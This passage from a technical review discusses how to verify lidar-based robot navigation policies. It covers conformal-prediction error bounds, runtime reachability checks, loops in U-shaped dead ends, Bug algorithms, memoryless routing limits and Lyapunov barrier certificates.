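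### Replacing the lidar formulas with a measured error

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* is later work on the same car that doesn't model the lidar, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate every beam. A network and a particle filter estimate the car's deviation from a reference path, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right in response. The verifier assumes only that the estimate's error stays within a bound, which the researchers get from recorded runs.

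The method is called conformal prediction. The simplest form involves measuring the error in 1,000 runs, sorting the results, and taking the 951st smallest as the limit. A new run under the same conditions then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limit. Because the errors are largest near the corner, the study sets separate limits for different parts of the track, which keeps the limits tight elsewhere.

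With these limits, the verifier computed reachable sets for 50 steps, or five seconds. In the setting with the smallest sets, the car stayed at least 21 cm from the walls, and the calculation took 212 hours. Most of the work came from the steering rule. Whenever the set of possible estimates includes both signs, the car may steer either way, and the verifier has to follow both branches. The researchers merge similar branches to limit their number:

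| Maximum number of branches | Proven distance from the walls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 20 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 21 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 21 cm | 212 hours |

This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it allows a 5 per cent chance that the errors exceed the limits and holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. But the method could account for reflections if they occur in the recorded runs, although large errors would make the reachable sets larger. The car is no longer mapless in the usual sense, because its controller follows a reference path through a known hallway.

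This study, from December 2025, still uses 21 beams, as most of the racing-car proofs did in 2020. Faster network verification alone is unlikely to raise that number. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, α,β-CROWN can bound a network and the robot's equation of motion together. The same calculation could in principle include formulas for known walls, but the tutorial's account of reachable sets doesn't include a lidar, so it's unknown how many beams this would allow.

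The 2026 TurtleBot3 study *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* uses 20 lidar values but checks only one decision ahead. The researchers limited the hidden layers to 26 neurons so that their verification tool could handle the network, and they list the need for small networks as a limitation.

### Computing reachable sets while the robot drives

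Calculations that take days must be done before deployment. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) instead compute a short reachable set every 0.2 seconds while a simulated TurtleBot3 is driving. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot moves less than 5 cm between checks.

The robot has learned to make a left turn between walls, and the researchers place obstacles in its way that weren't there in training. At each check, a tool called POLAR-Express calculates the positions the network could take the robot to over the next ten steps. If any of these overlap a detected obstacle, a backup controller takes over and steers around the obstacle at a constant distance. The network resumes control once the positions it could take the robot to are clear of obstacles.

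The check is fast partly because the verifier doesn't have to predict lidar readings. The network's inputs are the robot's position and heading, which a localisation program works out from the lidar scan and a map of the environment. For a mapless policy, the verifier would have to calculate how the new obstacle changes each beam's reading at every future step, the kind of calculation that made the racing car so hard to verify.

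Predicting further ahead makes the robot more cautious. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of predicted steps from 10 to 30, the backup controller's share of the driving time rose from 27 to 32 per cent, and a run took about 89 seconds instead of 78. Longer predictions also take more computing time and may miss the 0.2-second deadline.

The study shows that such checks can run in time on an ordinary laptop, but it doesn't prove that the whole system is safe. The researchers assume that the backup controller always gets the robot past the obstacle, and they acknowledge that it may leave the robot in a position from which the network can't recover. The calculation also starts from the robot's estimated position, apparently without allowing for localisation error. All the trials were in simulation.

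### What carries over to an unseen room

The methods differ most in what happens when the robot enters a room that the engineers never modelled:

| Method | Main assumptions | What it establishes | In an unseen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step collision queries | The obstacle appears in the readings | The policy never makes the specified mistake within the input limits | Still valid |
| Regions with linear readings | Map, fixed heading, linear motion, exact readings | No collision at any step from the safe starting regions | Needs a new map and proof |
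| Racing car, one turn | Map, model of the car, no faulty readings | At least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds | Needs a new map and proof |
| Racing car, joined segments | Five segment shapes, model of the car, no faulty readings | No collision on any finite track built from the segments | Valid only if the segments fit |
| Racing car, measured error | Reference path, model of the car, new runs like the recorded ones | No collision for five seconds, with 95% confidence | Needs new data and a new proof |
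| Checks during operation | Map, detected obstacles, safe backup controller | No collision predicted within the next few steps | Handles new obstacles, but needs a new map |

An engineer could verify a policy in many different rooms, but those rooms would only be a sample, like the runs in ordinary testing. The results would not prove that the policy avoids collisions in a new room, and verification would be very slow at the speeds reported for the racing car.

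Proofs about sensor readings avoid this problem because they don't depend on a particular room. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* could therefore reuse a verified safety component on a real robot without a new proof.

A map may not be necessary to prove that whole trajectories are free of collisions for a robot like the TurtleBot. Only a forward step can cause a collision, and the robot stops after every step. Suppose a set of one-step queries covered every arrangement of obstacles that a forward step could bring too close, including flat walls and obstacles on several beams at once. If the solver returned UNSAT for all of them, with no slack margin, the robot would keep its clearance however many steps it took, in any room with fixed obstacles. The three existing queries don't cover all these arrangements. No query on the current readings can cover a post hidden between two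 beams, and fixing that would require more beams rather than a map.

This shortcut doesn't work for the racing car. Its throttle is constant and its steering is limited to 15 degrees, which gives it a minimum turning radius of about 1.7 m. By the time a collision is one step away, no steering command can prevent it. The policy has to start turning many steps earlier. Whether it does so in time depends on the walls and the sensor readings, which the verifier can get only from a model of the surroundings.

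## Loops and dead ends in which the robot also moves forward

A policy can pass all six TurtleBot queries and still never reach a target that it could drive to. The following hand-written rule, which uses only the robot's current inputs, is an example. At each step, the robot follows the first line that applies:

1. If the beam straight ahead or either beam next to it reads less than 18.5 cm, turn right.
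2. If any of the three left-hand beams reads less than 30 cm, move forward, keeping the wall on the left.
3. If the target is within 15 degrees of straight ahead, move forward.
4. Otherwise, turn towards the target by the shorter way.

Line 1 satisfies the three collision queries. The loop queries require at least 20 cm of clearance in every direction, so line 1 never applies in them. Every turn then comes from line 4 and brings the robot closer to facing the target. Once the robot faces the target, it moves forward, so it can't turn on the spot forever.

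A U-shaped wall now stands between the robot and the target, with its opening towards the robot. The closed end is 1.2 m wide, the side walls are 1 m long, and the target is 2 m beyond the middle of the closed end. The robot starts just outside the opening, facing the closed end from 1.02 m away, and is 15 cm inside the line of the right-hand side wall.

- The target is almost straight ahead, so the robot drives 17 steps into the U and stops 17 cm from the closed end.
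- Line 1 makes it turn right six times. It now faces the opening, with the side wall on its left.
- Line 2 makes it follow that wall for 17 steps, until it is outside the U again.
- Its left-hand beams are now clear. The target is behind it and slightly to the right, so it turns right six times.

After 46 actions, the robot returns to its starting position and heading, and it repeats the same trip for ever. It could have reached the target by driving round the end of the side wall. A trained network would have the same fault if it chose the same actions for these 46 inputs.

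### Why a query without a map can't capture this loop

When a robot moves forward, a repeated observation doesn't prove that it is in a loop. On the way out of the U, the robot gets the same seven lidar readings at each of its first 12 positions, although it is moving steadily along the wall.

When the robot also moves forward, the two target inputs change, but even all nine inputs don't determine its position. The target distance places the robot on a circle around the target but doesn't show where on the circle it is. If identical posts stood in a ring around the target, the robot could receive the same nine numbers beside one post after another, then reach a gap in the ring and drive in. To prove a loop, the verifier must therefore show that the robot's position and heading recur.

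A query fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so it could calculate the robot's position. In the example, 17 steps one way cancel 17 steps the other way. The readings are harder to handle, because an exact query would have to require that a single arrangement of obstacles produce them at all 18 positions along the path. As with a single forward step, these constraints would not be linear. Without them, the solver could choose a different arrangement of obstacles at each position.

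Three patterns cover every in-place loop, but no finite list covers every travelling loop, because longer walls allow longer loops. Checking this example alone would take 46 copies of the network, with 1,472 ReLUs in total, and there are about 9 × 10²¹ possible sequences of 46 actions. Steps of 5 cm in twelve directions can also reach infinitely many points in a room, so a robot could circle an obstacle for ever on a slightly different path each time, without returning to exactly the same point.

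With a map, an engineer can easily check a single starting point by running the policy in an exact simulation and recording every position and heading. If the robot returns to an earlier position with the same heading, that proves it is in a loop.

### Bug algorithms: remembering where the wall was

A robot can escape from the U if it stores a few numbers. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) considered a point-sized robot that has its own coordinates and the target's, and detects obstacles only by touching them. Their Bug algorithms always bring the robot to the target if a route exists, and otherwise report in finite time that none does. The obstacles can have any shape, as long as each has a boundary of finite length and any finite area contains only finitely many obstacles.

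One of these algorithms, Bug2, works as follows:

1. Drive along the straight line from the start to the target. On hitting an obstacle, store the place as the hit point.
2. Follow the obstacle's boundary, always turning the same way, until it meets the line again at a point closer to the target than the hit point, with the way ahead free. Then return to step 1.
3. If the boundary leads back to the hit point before this happens, report that the target is unreachable.

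In the U, the hit point is about 2 m from the target and the opening is about 3 m from it, so a robot running Bug2 continues round the outside of the wall instead of turning back at the opening. The proof that Bug2 never loops uses the same comparison of distances. Each point where the robot leaves an obstacle is closer to the target than the last hit point, and the next hit point is closer still, so no hit point can occur twice.

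Bug1 is more cautious. The robot circles the whole obstacle, stores the boundary point closest to the target, and returns there before leaving. If D is the distance from start to target, pᵢ the perimeter of obstacle i, and nᵢ the number of times the straight line crosses its boundary, the path lengths are at most

Bug1: D + 1.5 · Σ pᵢ

Bug2: D + Σ nᵢpᵢ / 2

For the U, whose perimeter is about 6.4 m, this gives 12.7 m for Bug1 and 9.5 m for Bug2. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no algorithm with such limited information can guarantee much less than D + Σ pᵢ in every scene. So a long detour isn't evidence of a fault, and a test with a time limit can't reliably distinguish a loop from a proper search.

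The only target information Bug1 needs is distance and direction, much like the TurtleBot's two target inputs, but the robot must also store information and recognise the hit point when it returns. Position errors can interfere with this. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) simulated robots that estimate their position from noisy velocity measurements. Relatively little noise sharply reduced Bug2's success rate, and a robot running a related algorithm could mistake a new place for an old hit point.

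### What rules without memory cannot do

Research on sending messages through networks gives the clearest proofs that memory matters. In *Online Routing in Convex Subdivisions*, Bose, Brodnik and colleagues (2000) studied rules that choose a message's next node from the coordinates of the current node, its neighbours and the destination. They proved that every such rule that is deterministic and has no memory fails on some network that divides the plane into convex polygons.

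Bose and colleagues' proof places 16 nodes in a ring around the destination. Every second node is connected only to its two neighbours on the ring, whatever the rest of the network looks like, so a given rule always makes the same choice at that node. If the choices at two successive such nodes point towards each other, the message gets trapped between them in some network. If the choices all point the same way round the ring, the message either gets stuck in one of several other networks or circles the ring for ever.

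A little randomness or memory is enough to avoid this. Bose and colleagues proved that a rule using one random bit per step reaches the destination with probability 1 on every such network. *Local Routing in Convex Subdivisions* presents a rule that guarantees delivery by remembering a single bit.

A more recent proof, in *Local Routing on Ordered Θ-graphs* (van Renssen and Sakaguchi, 2025), allows the rule to use everything within h connections of the current node, which is closer to a lidar with limited range. The proof uses two networks that are identical within h connections of the start. In one, the left branch leads to the destination and the right branch is a dead end, and in the other the branches are swapped. A deterministic rule without memory makes the same choice at the start in both networks, so it enters the dead end in one of them. Whenever the message returns to the start,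 the rule sends it into the dead end again.

These theorems don't prove that every lidar policy without memory has such a trap, because a robot, unlike a message, has a heading. Suppose a corridor crosses the TurtleBot's path, with one end closed and the other leading to the target, both more than 1 m away. If the robot goes to the closed end first, it can turn round and come back facing the other way. Its target angle is now different, so it can drive past the starting point to the open end. The heading works as a small memory, and so does the robot's exact position between the corridor walls. But the robot doesn't receive its own coordinates, whereas the routing rules receive those of the current node. The theorems suggest testing a policy in pairs of rooms that differ only beyond the range of its lidar.

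Control theory has a related limit. Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi (2023), in *Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance*, explain that when there are obstacles, a controller whose output varies continuously with position and doesn't depend on time can at best reach the target from all starting points except a set with zero area. The TurtleBot's policy jumps between three actions, so the limit doesn't apply to it directly. Their controller switches between driving to the target and avoiding an obstacle, and it can run on lidar readings without a map. They prove that it always reaches the target, whatever the obstacles' shapes, if a safe path exists. The proof assumes a disc-shaped robot that can move in any direction at any moment, and it doesn't cover trained networks.

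### How memory changes the loop argument

A policy with memory is in a loop only if its stored values recur along with the robot's position and heading. With Bug2, for example, a robot in a maze-like obstacle may pass the same point several times and still reach the target, because it has a different hit point in memory each time. A verifier that treated every repeated position as a loop would reject Bug2, even though the algorithm provably reaches the target.

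Learned memory is much larger. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a recurrent network to navigate simulated houses using only its own movement and the target's position. It reached the target in 95 per cent of runs in new houses, mostly by following walls. When the researchers limited it to the current observation, its success rate fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of travel.

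The near-zero result doesn't apply to a lidar policy, which gets far more information from one observation. But it shows that this agent needs its memory to succeed, and that memory also makes loops hard to verify, because a loop would require all 3,072 of the network's internal values to recur. RNN-ProVe checks for unsafe actions but doesn't check for loops.

Wijmans and colleagues also compared the agent with a version of the Bug algorithm in which an oracle chose which way to turn at each wall. This version always arrived, which the trained agent was not guaranteed to do, but its paths were less efficient. It scored 46 per cent on a measure that compares each path with the shortest one, while the agent scored 63 per cent.

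### Local-Minimum Escaper

Recent systems try to recognise dead ends instead of relying on the policy to find its way out. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local-Minimum Escaper*, present a program, LME, that gives the robot intermediate targets, or subgoals. A separate planner then drives towards the current subgoal. At each step, LME does the following:

1. It samples random points within lidar range as candidates.
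2. It groups lidar points less than one robot diameter apart into a single obstacle, since the robot can't pass between them, and finds the obstacle that blocks the way to the target.
3. It scores each candidate. The score favours points near the target, near the closer edge of the blocking obstacle, and with a clear path from the robot and on to the target. It penalises sharp turns and paths that cross any of the robot's last eight positions.
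4. It keeps the previous subgoal unless the robot has nearly reached it or the new one scores much better.

An optimiser chose the weights in the score over 600 simulated runs, which took about an hour and a half. Gu and colleagues then tested LME on 100 difficult maps from BARN, a benchmark for navigation in tight spaces. They also combined it with two existing planners, the classical Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) and a learned policy called DRL-DCLP, without retraining either:

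| Method | Reached target | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 60.7% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| DWA with LME | 86.0% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| DRL-DCLP | 71.3% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| DRL-DCLP with LME | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| S³-FISVFH | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| LME with its own simple planner | 88.3% | 10.0% | 1.7% |

The fall in timeouts is consistent with LME freeing robots from dead ends. LME improves safety less, and DRL-DCLP collided slightly more often with LME than without it. S³-FISVFH won the 2025 BARN competition, but on one map it drove in circles endlessly. In four real scenes with a TurtleBot2, DRL-DCLP got stuck every time, while LME reached the target.

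Gu and colleagues don't prove that LME always reaches the goal, and its design allows loops. In the training simulation, the robot made five decisions a second, so the eight remembered positions covered only 1.6 seconds. Its lidar scanned a full circle with a range of 15 m, enough to detect the whole U in the earlier example. In a dead end that extends beyond the lidar's range, LME would treat the space it can't observe as free and might send the robot back in once the old positions had dropped out of memory. The random candidates make an exact repeat unlikely but don't guarantee an escape.

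Dead ends are even harder for vehicles that can't turn on the spot. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained for a car-like robot that must combine forward and reverse moves. The policy escaped more often than classical planners did, but its overall success rate was only moderate.

### Proving arrival with a value that must fall

A certificate can rule out loops of every length without listing them. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a second network that assigns a number V(x) to every state x of the system. If x′ is the state that follows x under the policy, V must meet three conditions, for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

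- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state outside the target region with V(x) ≤ β.

From any starting state, V falls by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the target. V can never climb to α, so the system never becomes unsafe. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the system must reach the target. The system can't loop on the way, because returning to an earlier state would return V to an earlier value. No valid certificate exists for the policy in the U if the starting states include the robot's starting position. Even for a good policy there, distance to the target wouldn't work as V, because the robot must first drive away from the target.

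The verifier has to check only one step at a time, which was crucial for the test case, a simulated spacecraft docking with another. Most of the trained networks that docked reliably needed at least 50 steps on average, and a query with 50 copies of the network would probably have been too hard to solve. Mandal and colleagues instead checked the conditions with Marabou. Whenever it found a violation, they added nearby states to the training data and retrained both the policy and the certificate.

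A single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis. To cover more distant starts, the researchers linked several policies, each with its own certificate, so that each brings the spacecraft into the region where the next can take over. Five linked policies extended the range to 11 m, with an average total time of 7.7 hours. The proof guarantees only slow progress, because with ε at 10⁻⁷, V could take up to ten million steps to fall by 1.

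The method depends on the third condition, which requires the verifier to calculate x′. This is straightforward for the spacecraft because two numbers for position and two for velocity describe its state completely, and known equations of motion give the next state exactly from the current state and the thrust. There are no walls, and the policy's inputs contain everything that determines what happens next. A mapless robot's inputs don't contain enough to determine its next observation. An engineer with a map could try to train a certificate for one room, but without a map, V would have to fall for every possible next observation, even in rooms where the target is unreachable.

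*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a solution for unknown rooms. Its controller uses two learned functions, one that measures safety from lidar readings and one that measures progress from the target's distance and direction. The controller approximately predicts the next observation from the current one and chooses an action that meets the safety and progress conditions. In a U-shaped trap, there may be no such action. The controller then stores the current progress value and explores at random along the obstacle, still enforcing the safety condition, until the value falls below the stored one. This test is similar to Bug2's comparison with the hit point.

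Dawson and colleagues prove that the robot eventually arrives if both functions are valid, but training makes them valid only with high probability. The analysis also leaves out sensor noise and obstacles with spikes thin enough to fit between two beams. The guarantee applies to their controller, which uses the two functions to choose actions, so it can't certify an already trained navigation policy.
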